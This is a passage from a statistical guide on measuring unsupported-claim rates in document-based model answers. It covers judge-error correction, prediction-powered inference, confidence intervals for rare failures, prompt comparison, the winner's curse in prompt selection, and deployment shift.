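A judge with 95% accuracy would therefore help with a template that fails one time in ten but not with one that fails one time in fifty. Lee and colleagues tested seven current judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, a similar test. Neither test requires checking answers against a source, so a team has to measure its own judge on its own material.

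Much of the judge's disadvantage comes from uncertainty about its error rates. If the team in the example knew the sensitivity and specificity exactly, the interval from 1,000 judged answers would be ±1.9 points, the same as from 200 human labels. *Noisy but Valid* (Rodrigues, 2026) finds a similar gap in tests of whether a failure rate is below a safety limit. The paper's method estimates the judge's error rates from a small set of human labels, then adjusts the pass mark for the uncertainty in those estimates. It performed significantly worse than an ideal test that used the true error rates.

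### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. If people labeled a random sample of the test answers, the share they failed is itself an estimate of *h*, and the correction throws it away. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, makes direct use of it. It starts with the share of answers the judge flags and subtracts the judge's average overcount on the human-labeled sample:

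*h* = *f* − (*f*ₛ − *h*ₛ)

Here *f*ₛ is the share of the sample that the judge flags and *h*ₛ is the share that people mark as failing. Suppose the judge flags 66 of 1,000 answers, and both people and the judge label a separate random sample of 200. If people mark 4 of the 200 as failing and the judge flags 13, the estimate is 6.6% − (6.5% − 2.0%), or 2.1%, and the team doesn't need to estimate Se or Sp to get it.

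A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ, for how much to rely on the judge:

*h* = *h*ₛ + λ(*f* − *f*ₛ)

The method is plain PPI when λ = 1 and human grading alone when λ = 0. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones. In the example it is about 0.21, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels and comes to 2.0%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that when the human-labeled answers are a random sample from the same population as the rest, plain PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge. For yes-or-no labels and large samples, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any standard method can be. Their formulas give these 95% intervals for the example, with 200 random human labels and 1,000 judged answers:

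| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±4.3 points |
| Plain PPI | ±3.5 points |
| Human labels alone | ±1.9 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±1.8 points |

The judge's 1,000 labels narrow the interval from the human labels by only one or two tenths of a percentage point, and an unlimited number would narrow it to ±1.7 points. These figures are approximate because the team has to estimate the best weight from 200 random answers, of which only about 4 are unsupported. The judge is more useful when unsupported answers are common. At a true rate of 30%, unlimited labels from the same judge would make the interval about 40% narrower.

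Chen, Lu and colleagues also compared the methods on real human votes from Chatbot Arena, using a random 10% as the labeled sample. Across 1,000 random splits, 90% intervals from PPI++ averaged 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true rate about 90% of the time. Intervals from plain PPI averaged 35 to 44 points, and those from Rogan–Gladen averaged 76 to 96 points, which makes the Rogan–Gladen intervals almost useless. The widths don't carry over to a faithfulness test, because the votes were split fairly evenly and the judges were poor, but the ranking of the methods agrees with the theory.

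*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method intended to make better use of a small number of human labels. The method finds the combination of *h*, sensitivity and specificity that best fits all the labels, but restricts the judge's error rates to ranges that the human-labeled answers make plausible. This adds a little bias but reduces random error. Mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true rate, was up to about 9% lower than with methods that treat all answers alike. Another version groups answers by the judge's confidence and lets the error rates differ between groups. Its mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than that of the strongest alternative, with the largest gains when human labels were few.

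### If the calibration answers came from somewhere else

PPI is more precise only if the labeled answers are a random sample of the answers under test. Teams often want to reuse labels from an earlier test or from a set with extra bad answers. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen has an advantage in these cases because it requires only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity be the same in the labeled set and the test set. The other methods also require the true rate to be the same.

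For example, a team might take the judge's results from a calibration set in which half the answers are unsupported. With a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, the judge flags 45% of that set. The team then applies each method to the 1,000 answers with a true rate of 2%:

| Method | Estimated rate |
|---|---|
| Raw flagged share | 6.6% |
| Share of calibration answers that people failed | 50% |
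| Plain PPI | 6.6% − (45% − 50%) = 11.6% |
| Share of flagged and passed answers that people failed, applied to the new answers | 19.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.0% |

The fourth method goes wrong because 14% of the answers the judge passed in the calibration set were unsupported, compared with 0.3% in the test. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with a test accuracy of 50% and calibration accuracies from 25% to 75%, where only the Rogan–Gladen method stayed unbiased.

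This result depends on the judge making mistakes at the same rates in both sets. Lee and colleagues consider that reasonable when the judge and its instructions don't change, but they list answer length, style and type of prompt as things that could make the rates differ. The kind of unsupported claim could also matter. If the calibration set contains mostly invented names and the new template produces subtle misreadings, the judge's sensitivity will probably be lower on the new template's answers.

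A team that can choose which of its test answers get human grades has little reason to rely on this assumption, because it can have people grade a random sample and use PPI++. If it includes more answers from rare strata, it can weight the graded answers to account for their chances of selection, as with oversampled questions. Rogan–Gladen is for teams that can't get new human labels.

### Checking the flags by hand

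A judge is often more useful for deciding which answers people should read than for producing the final labels. In a two-stage check of the same 1,000 answers, people grade all 66 that the judge flagged and a random 300 of the 934 it passed. Suppose they confirm 17 of the flags and find 1 unsupported answer among the 300. Each of those 300 represents 934/300, or about 3.1, of the passed answers, so the estimated rate is

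(17 + 1 × 3.1) / 1,000 = 2.0%

False alarms no longer affect the estimate, because people have rejected them. The calculation doesn't use Se or Sp, so the team needs no separate calibration set. A worse judge would make the check more work or the estimate less precise, but it wouldn't bias the estimate.

The remaining uncertainty about these 1,000 answers comes from the ones nobody read. An exact 95% interval for 1 error in 300 goes up to about 1.8%, so the judge may have missed as many as 17 answers, and the rate could be from 1.8% to 3.4%. As an estimate for similar questions in general, the result has an interval of roughly ±1.0 point, compared with ±1.4 points from grading 366 answers chosen entirely at random.

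Human grading mistakes among the answers the judge passed have a large effect on the estimated rate, because each one counts about three times. If people wrongly failed 1% of the 300 passed answers, the estimate would rise by almost one percentage point, so a second person should check every answer they fail.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested a more general version in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They sorted answers into ten groups by the judge's score, had people grade a random sample from each group in proportion to its size, and weighted the results. One test used 19 systems that answer questions with citations. People had already graded 1,000 answers from each system, so the researchers could make an estimate from 250 of those grades and compare it with the result from all 1,000. For most systems, sampling without the groups gave about 1.5 to 3 times the mean squared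 error of sampling with them. With the groups, the best possible linear adjustment using the judge's scores, of the kind PPI makes, reduced the error by at most another 5.3%.

Grading more answers from the groups where the judge's scores indicated more uncertainty reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as 49.5%, but increased it by 71.7% for one system. The judge had given that system's top group scores close to 1, so the rule cut the number of answers checked in that group from 25 to 5, although people found that 23% of the group's answers were unsupported. The sample of passed answers in a two-stage check should also be large, because the judge can give high scores to unsupported answers.

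### One calibration set for two templates

A team comparing templates may be tempted to estimate the judge's error rates on answers from one template and use them for both. In the example at the end of the previous section, two templates had the same true rate of 10%, but the judge was more lenient with the formatted one:

| Template | Flagged | Corrected with the plain template's error rates | Corrected with its own error rates |
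|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (Se 80%, Sp 95%) | 12.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Formatted (Se 60%, Sp 98%) | 7.8% | 3.7% | 10.0% |

Sharing the calibration makes the false difference bigger, increasing it from 4.7 to 6.3 points. When two templates share the same Se and Sp, the difference between their corrected rates is

(*f*₁ − *f*₂) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The correction therefore only divides the raw difference by a number below 1, so it can't change which template looks better, however inaccurate the judge is.

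Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two judges read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct choice. On biology questions, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead with Mistral Large as the judge:

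| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with the shared calibration set put the wrong model ahead, with high confidence. The judge, Mistral Large, had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so its error rates on Qwen's answers didn't apply to Gemma's. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated the lead, and its interval missed the true value.

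Fiedler recommends reporting *J*, which is Se + Sp − 1, for each system and the difference in *J* between systems. A low *J* makes any correction unstable. A clear difference in *J* rules out sharing a calibration across systems, but sharing can still mislead when no clear difference is found. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet shared calibration gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, although the two models were almost equal.

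For low hallucination rates, comparing *J* can miss the problem entirely. If a team corrects one template's rate with error rates from another, the resulting bias is

[*h* × (difference in Se) − (1 − *h*) × (difference in Sp)] / *J*

where *h* is the first template's true rate, each difference is the first template's value minus the other's, and *J* belongs to the template that supplied the error rates. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% on one template, and 82% and 98% on another. *J* is 0.80 for both. But if the second template's true rate is 2%, correcting it with the first template's error rates gives −1.75%. When errors are rare, the team should compare the specificities themselves.

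Separate calibration requires more human labels and adds noise. Lee and colleagues ranked six models on Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw labels gave the right order in 86% of random splits, but the corrected rates did so in only 46% when a tenth of the data was available for calibration. The correction helped with weaker judges. Gemini 3 Flash's raw labels never gave the right order, while its corrected rates did in 37% of splits. For two or three finalist templates, a two-stage check of each is often a better use of people's time, because it doesn't depend on the judge treating the templates alike.

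## How many answers to test, and how to choose between prompts

Even when every label is correct, a measured rate depends on which questions and answers happened to be in the sample. Low rates are especially hard to measure. At a true rate of 2%, a test of 200 answers will contain only about four failures, and one more or one fewer changes the measured rate by half a percentage point.

### An interval for a low rate

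Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test questions as a random sample from a much larger population and recommends the standard formula for a 95% interval. If *p* is the share of *n* answers that contain an unsupported claim, the interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that this approximation is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred questions. In its simulations, where true accuracies were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the 95% intervals from 100-question tests contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

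The problem is worse at low rates. With a true rate of 2% and 100 answers, the interval contains the true rate only about 87% of the time. About 13% of such tests have no failures, and the formula then gives an interval from 0% to 0%.

The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend, avoids this. For each possible true rate, it works out how far the measured rate could plausibly fall from it, and it includes the true rates for which the actual result is close enough. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are

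[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

In the same example, it contains the true rate 95% of the time. These are the two intervals for a measured rate of 2%:

| Unsupported answers | Standard formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 10.5% |
| 4 in 200 | 0.1% to 3.9% | 0.8% to 5.0% |
| 20 in 1,000 | 1.1% to 2.9% | 1.3% to 3.1% |
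| 100 in 5,000 | 1.6% to 2.4% | 1.6% to 2.4% |

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval that initially treats all rates as equally likely. For 20 failures in 1,000 answers, it gives almost the same limits as the Wilson interval. Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than the titles of their papers suggest, because Miller's formula assumes a large number of questions. For hallucination rates, the number of failures is a better guide to whether the sample is large enough than the number of answers is.

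### When no answer fails

If none of *n* answers contains an unsupported claim, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. This limit is the rate *p* at which all *n* answers would be clean only 5% of the time, so it solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. A clean test of 300 answers shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean answers. The 95% Wilson interval for 0 in 300 goes up to 1.3% because it is two-sided, so it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end instead of 5%.

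Researchers use the same rule for drug side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked before interpreting a count of zero. For prompt tests, this means asking how many bad answers the graders catch. If they catch only 70%, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1.4% after 300 answers with no detected failure. The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. If a model correctly handles all 80 false-premise questions in a test, its failure rate on such questions could still be nearly 4%.

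Requiring zero failures also rejects many good templates. A template with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of producing 300 answers without a failure. A team can allow some failures if it tests more answers. To show that the rate is below 1%, it needs to test about 470 answers if one fails, 630 if two fail, or 1,050 if five fail.

### Claims in the same answer

The formulas above assume independent results. That is reasonable for answers to randomly chosen questions, but claims within an answer often fail together, so 1,000 claims from 200 answers carry less information than 1,000 claims from separate answers. The design effect measures the loss:

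1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of claims per answer, and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same answer. ρ is 0 if the claims fail independently and 1 if each answer's claims are always all supported or all unsupported. With five claims per answer and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so the 1,000 claims give about as much information as 455 independent ones. If 20 of the 1,000 are unsupported, the Wilson interval runs from 1.1% to 3.7%, instead of the 1.3% to 3.1% calculated by treating all the claims as independent.

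The correlation varies, so the team should estimate it instead of assuming a value. In the legal study from the first section, GPT-4's unsupported claims were hardly bunched within answers. The design effect is only about 1.25 if every answer is assumed to have the average 13.5 claims. Miller reports larger effects on tests whose questions come in groups. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the correct standard error was 1.88 times the naive one, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one.

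Miller's clustered standard error doesn't require equal numbers of claims. Let *uᵢ* be the number of unsupported claims in answer *i*, *mᵢ* the total number of claims in it, *p* the claim-level rate and *n* the number of claims in all the answers. The standard error is approximately

√(Σ(*uᵢ* − *p* × *mᵢ*)²) / *n*

This method still relies on a bell curve, and Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals are too narrow when there are few clusters. A team that reports the answer-level rate avoids correlated claims because each answer counts once, but it still has to cluster questions that paraphrase each other or come from the same page.

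### More questions or more runs

Miller separates the variation between questions from the variation between runs of the same question. If a team asks *n* questions *K* times each, the variance of the measured rate is

(variance between questions + average variance between runs / *K*) / *n*

More runs reduce only the second part. In each row of this invented example, the overall rate is 5%, and the last three columns give the approximate 95% margin in percentage points:

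| Pattern of failures | 200 questions, one run | 200 questions, four runs | 800 questions, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of questions fail every time | ±3.0 | ±3.0 | ±1.5 |
| 10% of questions fail half the time | ±3.0 | ±2.3 | ±1.5 |
| Every question fails 5% of the time | ±3.0 | ±1.5 | ±1.5 |

For the same number of answers to label, using new questions is always at least as good as running the same questions again. Repeated runs make sense when suitable questions are scarce, as they often are in a rare stratum. Treating the 800 answers from four runs as independent would give ±1.5 in every row, which is correct only for the last row.

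A common mistake is to run the whole test several times and report how much the score varies. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this measures only the variation between runs, because the questions never change. In the first row of the table, every run would give the same score, although the true margin is ±3.0 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing (2026) found the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines to be 40% to 60% too small.

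Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to make results more stable, because that changes the system under test. Lowering it may not fully stabilize the results either. *MARO* (2026), which tests question answering over Korean policy reports, cites evidence that outputs vary even under settings that should be deterministic.

### Comparing two prompts

Two prompts should answer the same questions, because some questions are hard under any wording. The comparison can then ignore the questions on which both prompts succeed or both fail. Suppose a team tests prompts A and B on 500 questions:

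| | B supported | B unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| A supported | 435 | 15 |
| A unsupported | 30 | 20 |

A fails on 50 questions (10%) and B on 35 (7%). McNemar's test uses only the 45 questions on which exactly one of them fails. If the prompts were equally reliable, each of those questions would be as likely to go against A as against B. The test statistic is

(30 − 15)² / (30 + 15) = 5.0

and the *p*-value is about 0.025, meaning that equally reliable prompts would produce a split at least this uneven about 2.5% of the time. If the team had wrongly treated the results as two separate samples, the *p*-value would have been about 0.09. The estimated difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 5.6, so the improvement could be tiny.

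Software offers several versions of the test. For these counts, the exact version gives a *p*-value of 0.036, and the version with a "continuity correction" gives 0.037. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. They advise against both the exact and the continuity-corrected versions, which miss too many real differences. They prefer the mid-*p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed result from the two-sided exact *p*-value. It gives 0.026 here, and its false-positive rate never exceeded the intended 5% in their scenarios. The plain version's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, by at most 0.4 percentage points.

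Before running a comparison, the team should check that the test is large enough. The number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v* / δ²

where *v* is the variance of the difference on a single question. With one run per question, *v* is the share of questions on which only one prompt fails, minus δ². If that share is 9%, detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 780 questions, so the test above had only about a 60% chance of success. Detecting a 1-point difference when the share is 5% takes about 3,900. Miller's own example, with different assumptions, needs about 1,000 questions to detect 3 points.

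Repeated runs can reduce these numbers more than they help with a single rate. Wang compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that results usually varied more between runs than between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing by question cut that to 8 points, and also averaging many runs cut it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, so the gain may differ for unsupported claims, especially when most errors are persistent. The Python library in *evalci* (2026) can do paired and clustered analyses.

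### Choosing the best of many prompts

Teams often write far more than two prompts. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true rate of 5%, and a team tests each on 200 questions. The standard error of each measured rate is 1.54 points. The lowest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors below the mean, so the best prompt should score about

5% − 1.87 × 1.54% = 2.1%

An exact calculation gives 2.4%, because counts of rare failures don't quite follow a bell curve. The team would appear to have cut the rate by more than half, although all the prompts are equally good. If the prompts answer the same questions, their scores tend to rise and fall together, which makes the apparent improvement smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the best score would be about 3%.

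This is the winner's curse. It also occurs when some prompts really are better. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard result for the share of the winner's apparent advantage that is real. If the prompts' true rates have standard deviation *s* and the measurement error has standard deviation *e*, that share is

*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

For example, let the true rates of 20 prompts vary around 5% with a standard deviation of 1 point:

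| Questions per prompt | Best prompt's measured rate | Its true rate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 2.7% | 3.5% |

Choosing the best-scoring prompt helps, because 4.0% is lower than the average of 5%. But the score used to choose the prompt greatly understates its hallucination rate.

Automatic prompt optimizers, which have a model rewrite a prompt repeatedly and keep the versions that score best, have the same problem on a larger scale. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classification and arithmetic tasks. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions were better than the one they would have replaced. When the programs reused the same 16 questions to choose between versions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on new ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.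 In two published optimizers, the gain on 16 validation questions overstated the real gain by up to 26 points for GEPA and 7 points for MIPROv2.

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, found a milder effect with GPT-5 as the optimizer. Across 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation questions and 5.2 points on test questions that the optimizer never saw. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) chose a prompt using 24 tasks scored by a judge. The average score on 500 tasks about other topics rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the 24 tasks. The paper attributes the gap to choosing the prompt on a small sample with a noisy judge.

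Small test sets can also hide real differences between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two sets of prompts for checking whether claims were supported both scored 16 out of 24 on the development examples but differed by 8.3 points on 120 new ones. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) found that the prompt chosen on a small sample was typically only 1.7 points better than the average candidate on unused questions.

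The gap isn't inevitable. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) refined prompts on 150 clinical notes and found little difference when it tested them on another 150 kept for a single final check. None of these studies measured hallucination rates in document-based answers, so their percentages don't apply to that task. But the winner's curse can still occur there, because it requires only noisy scores and many candidates, which are both common in prompt testing.

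### Using the holdout set once

A single run on the holdout set avoids the winner's curse, because its results play no part in choosing the template. Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the measured gain. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so the holdout set needs to be large as well as unused.

Reusing the test set brings the bias back. Suppose a template whose rate of unsupported claims is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a team's release test by luck. If the team tries ten such templates and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A *p*-value from McNemar's test has the same weakness. Hu and Tang note that its guarantee applies to one candidate chosen in advance and tested on new questions.

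Another way to misuse the final results is to search them for a better candidate prompt. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) checked whether an optimizer for toxicity detection had discarded its best prompt. Among 5 to 17 candidates, the one that scored best on the test data seemed to beat the returned prompt by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers chose the best candidate on half of the data and measured it on the other half, the advantage was −0.001.

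Feeding test failures back into the prompt inflates its test score. In an experiment by Mitra and Mahmud, accuracy was 95.3% when the prompt optimizer had access to the test questions and 73.4% when it did not.

A team that wants to compare several finalists on the holdout set should freeze the list first. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for this, which repeatedly splits a new set of questions in two after the search. One part determines how much weight each shortlisted prompt gets, and the other measures the weighted result. The average over many splits estimates how well that way of choosing performs on new questions, including the effect of choosing, but it isn't the rate of any one prompt. A team with two finalists can more simply run both on 1,000 holdout questions and accept a small bias. If both have a true rate of 2%, the better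 score understates it by at most about 0.25 percentage points on average.

A team that plans two attempts can also allow a 2.5% chance of error in each, which keeps the total at or below 5%. Each attempt then needs about 370 answers with no failures, instead of 300, to show that the rate is below 1%, and the second attempt needs new questions. *TextReg* (2026) warns that even with a fresh holdout set, an optimized prompt can do well on questions from the same source and worse on related tasks.

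### A release rule written in advance

The release rule should be written before the holdout run. It should include the limits, the definitions, the denominator, the weights for each stratum, and what happens if the template fails.

The limit should apply to the upper end of the interval instead of the measured rate. Suppose the limit is 3% and the test has 1,000 answers. Under a rule based on the measured rate, up to 29 unsupported answers would pass. If the 95% upper bound has to be below 3%, the most that can pass is 21. (This is a one-sided Wilson bound, which uses *z* = 1.645.) The chances of passing are:

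| True rate | Measured rate below 3% | Upper bound below 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Over 99% | 95% |
| 2% | 98% | 64% |
| 3% | 47% | 5% |
| 3.5% | 17% | Under 1% |

If the team uses a rule based on the measured rate, it will release a template whose true rate is at the limit almost half the time. Under the stricter rule, it will also block a template with a true rate of 2% about a third of the time, and it can reduce these mistaken blocks only by testing more answers.

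Severe errors need their own limit, because an overall rate of 2% could consist of harmless details or wrong drug doses. If none of the 1,000 answers contains a severe error, the severe-error rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take 3,000 random answers, but testing extra questions from the risky stratum can reduce that number. If questions about doses are 10% of traffic, 300 of them without a severe error show that the rate in that stratum is below 1%, so severe dose errors affect less than 0.1% of all traffic. Severe errors on other subjects need a separate check.

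The rule also needs a minimum rate of useful answers, since a template can meet every other limit by declining too often. For example, a team could require that at least 85% of answerable questions get a fully supported answer, and apply this limit to the lower bound. A result of 790 out of 900 (88%) would pass, because its lower bound is 86%. Since a template has to meet every limit, checking several doesn't make a bad template more likely to pass by luck, but it does give a good template more chances to fail, which is another reason for a large test.

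Any change to the configuration after release calls for a regression run. This repeats a fixed set of questions, including past failures, and compares each answer with the previous version's. In one of Mitra and Mahmud's tests, a new prompt got only one fewer of 49 legal questions right than the old prompt, but it fixed 8 answers and broke 9. They also cite Ma and colleagues (2024), who studied updates to hosted models for toxicity detection and found that some previously correct predictions became wrong in 87.9% of the cases where overall accuracy improved.

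The team should first run the old configuration twice to see how many answers change by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a similar check on two samples from the same model, and sets limits in advance on how large a difference is acceptable. The team needs such a limit because a non-significant McNemar test doesn't show that a change is harmless, since the test may simply have been too small.

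For example, a team might accept a change only if the 95% upper bound on the increase in the rate is below 1 percentage point. If 15 of 1,000 questions fail only under the new version and 15 only under the old one, the estimated increase is zero and the upper bound is 0.9 points, so the change passes. With 500 questions and the same failure rates, the upper bound would be about 1.3 points, so the team would have to test more questions before releasing the change.

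## Why a measured rate may not hold in deployment

A template can have an unsupported-claim rate of 2% in a careful release test and 5% a month later. The test's confidence interval covers only the random variation from sampling similar questions and running the same configuration on them. After release, users may ask different questions, and parts of the configuration may change. A team can work out the effect of some changes from its saved test results, but others require a new run or new questions.

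| Change after the test | What fails | Could the test data reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of questions | The average uses the wrong weights | Yes, if the team tested each kind and knows the new mix |
| New kinds of question | No tested answer resembles the new ones | No |
| Documents and retrieval | The model receives different passages | Partly, if the team reruns the test on the new collection |
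| Model version | The same prompt produces different answers | Only in a rerun |
| Surrounding software | Users' questions reach the model with other instructions or history | Only if the test takes the same route as users do |
| Judge's error rates | The correction removes too many flags or too few | Only for kinds of answer that people have labeled |

### A different mix of questions

Suppose 90% of a service's test questions are routine and 10% ask about exceptions to a policy. Of the answers, 1% are unsupported for routine questions and 11% for exceptions, so the overall rate is

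0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2.0%

The organization then changes its policy, and exceptions grow to 40% of the questions:

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 11% = 5.0%

The overall rate has more than doubled, although the system answers each kind of question as well as before.

The team can calculate the new rate from the old answers. Let *h*(*x*) be the chance that the answer to question *x* contains an unsupported claim. The rate in deployment is the average of *h*(*x*) over the questions users ask, and multiplying and dividing by *p*_test(*x*) turns it into an average over the test questions:

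Σ *p*_deploy(*x*) × *h*(*x*) = Σ *p*_test(*x*) × *w*(*x*) × *h*(*x*)

where *w*(*x*) = *p*_deploy(*x*) / *p*_test(*x*). Statisticians call this importance weighting. Each tested answer counts *w*(*x*) times:

| Kind | Tested | Unsupported | Share in test | Share in deployment | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 9 | 90% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Exception | 100 | 11 | 10% | 40% | 4 |

The weighted count of unsupported answers is 9 × 0.67 + 11 × 4 = 50, or 5.0% of 1,000.

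Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because it relies heavily on a few answers. If every answer has the same variance σ², the weighted average has variance σ² × Σ*w*² / (Σ*w*)², while a plain average of *m* answers has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

*m* = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² = 1,000² / (400 + 1,600) = 500

After weighting, the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 500 unweighted ones. The loss is greater in this example because the answers with the largest weights also fail most often. The 95% interval is about ±2.5 percentage points, the same as for roughly 300 random answers from the new mix.

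Real traffic can change by more than this. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections and voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share was more than 5% on Election Day. If one in ten answers about voting contained an error, those answers would have added about 0.05 percentage points to the overall error rate in the earlier week and more than 0.5 on Election Day. Anthropic had predicted an increase. A team that can predict such a change can calculate its error rate for several mixes of topics before release.

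Broad strata can hide changes in the mix of requests within them. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures than in better-known contests. If those requests fail more often than questions about registration, a rate measured for all election questions together will be wrong whenever the share of those requests changes.

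A team that hasn't sorted its questions into kinds can train a classifier to tell test questions from deployed ones. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, give the formula for turning its output into weights:

*w*(*x*) = [P(deployed | *x*) / P(test | *x*)] × [P(test) / P(deployed)]

If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both, the second factor is 1. In the example, it should give a policy exception an 80% chance of having come from deployment, which produces the weight of 4 in the table (0.8 / 0.2). Lin and colleagues warn that getting reliable estimates from raw text is infeasible. They recommend embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, but these often have 384 to 1,024 dimensions and can still produce extreme weights. A few named strata are usually safer for a test of ordinary size.

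The method assumes that *h*(*x*) hasn't changed. If the new questions about exceptions concern a harder policy than the tested ones did, the 11% rate is wrong for them, and reweighting can't correct it.

### Kinds of question nobody tested

Now suppose 5% of traffic consists of a kind of question the test didn't include, while the other 95% keeps the original mix. For the new questions, *p*_test(*x*) is zero, so the weight is undefined and the team has no answers to apply it to. The familiar questions contribute 0.95 × 2.0%, or 1.9 percentage points. The new ones contribute nothing if all their answers are supported and 5 points if none are, so the overall rate could be anything from 1.9% to 6.9%.

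If a share *u* of traffic is untested and the rest has rate *r*, the overall rate is between (1 − *u*)*r* and (1 − *u*)*r* + *u*. This range has width *u*, and reweighting the results or adding more questions like those already tested does not narrow it.

A small test of the new kind of question is a better way to lower the upper limit than assuming that the prompt fails on it no more often than on policy exceptions. That assumption would lower the limit to about 2.5%, but nothing in the test data supports it. If people grade 60 random questions of the new kind and find no unsupported answers, the rule of three puts the failure rate on that kind below about 5%. The new kind then adds at most about 0.25 points, and the upper limit falls to about 2.2%, leaving aside the sampling error in the original 2.0%.

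The questions people ask vary a great deal between groups. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared groups of English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million queries sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They used MAUVE, a similarity score on which values closer to 0 mean a greater difference. It averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts, but only 0.05 between places such as California and Tokyo. The questions asked during a pilot in one region may therefore poorly represent those asked in another.

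Seegmiller and Preum also trained small models on prompts from one period, user group or region and tested them on another. On average, these models lost 73% of head-to-head comparisons with models trained on matching prompts. GPT-4o chose the winners by which answer it preferred, so the figure isn't a hallucination rate, and it concerns training rather than prompt templates.

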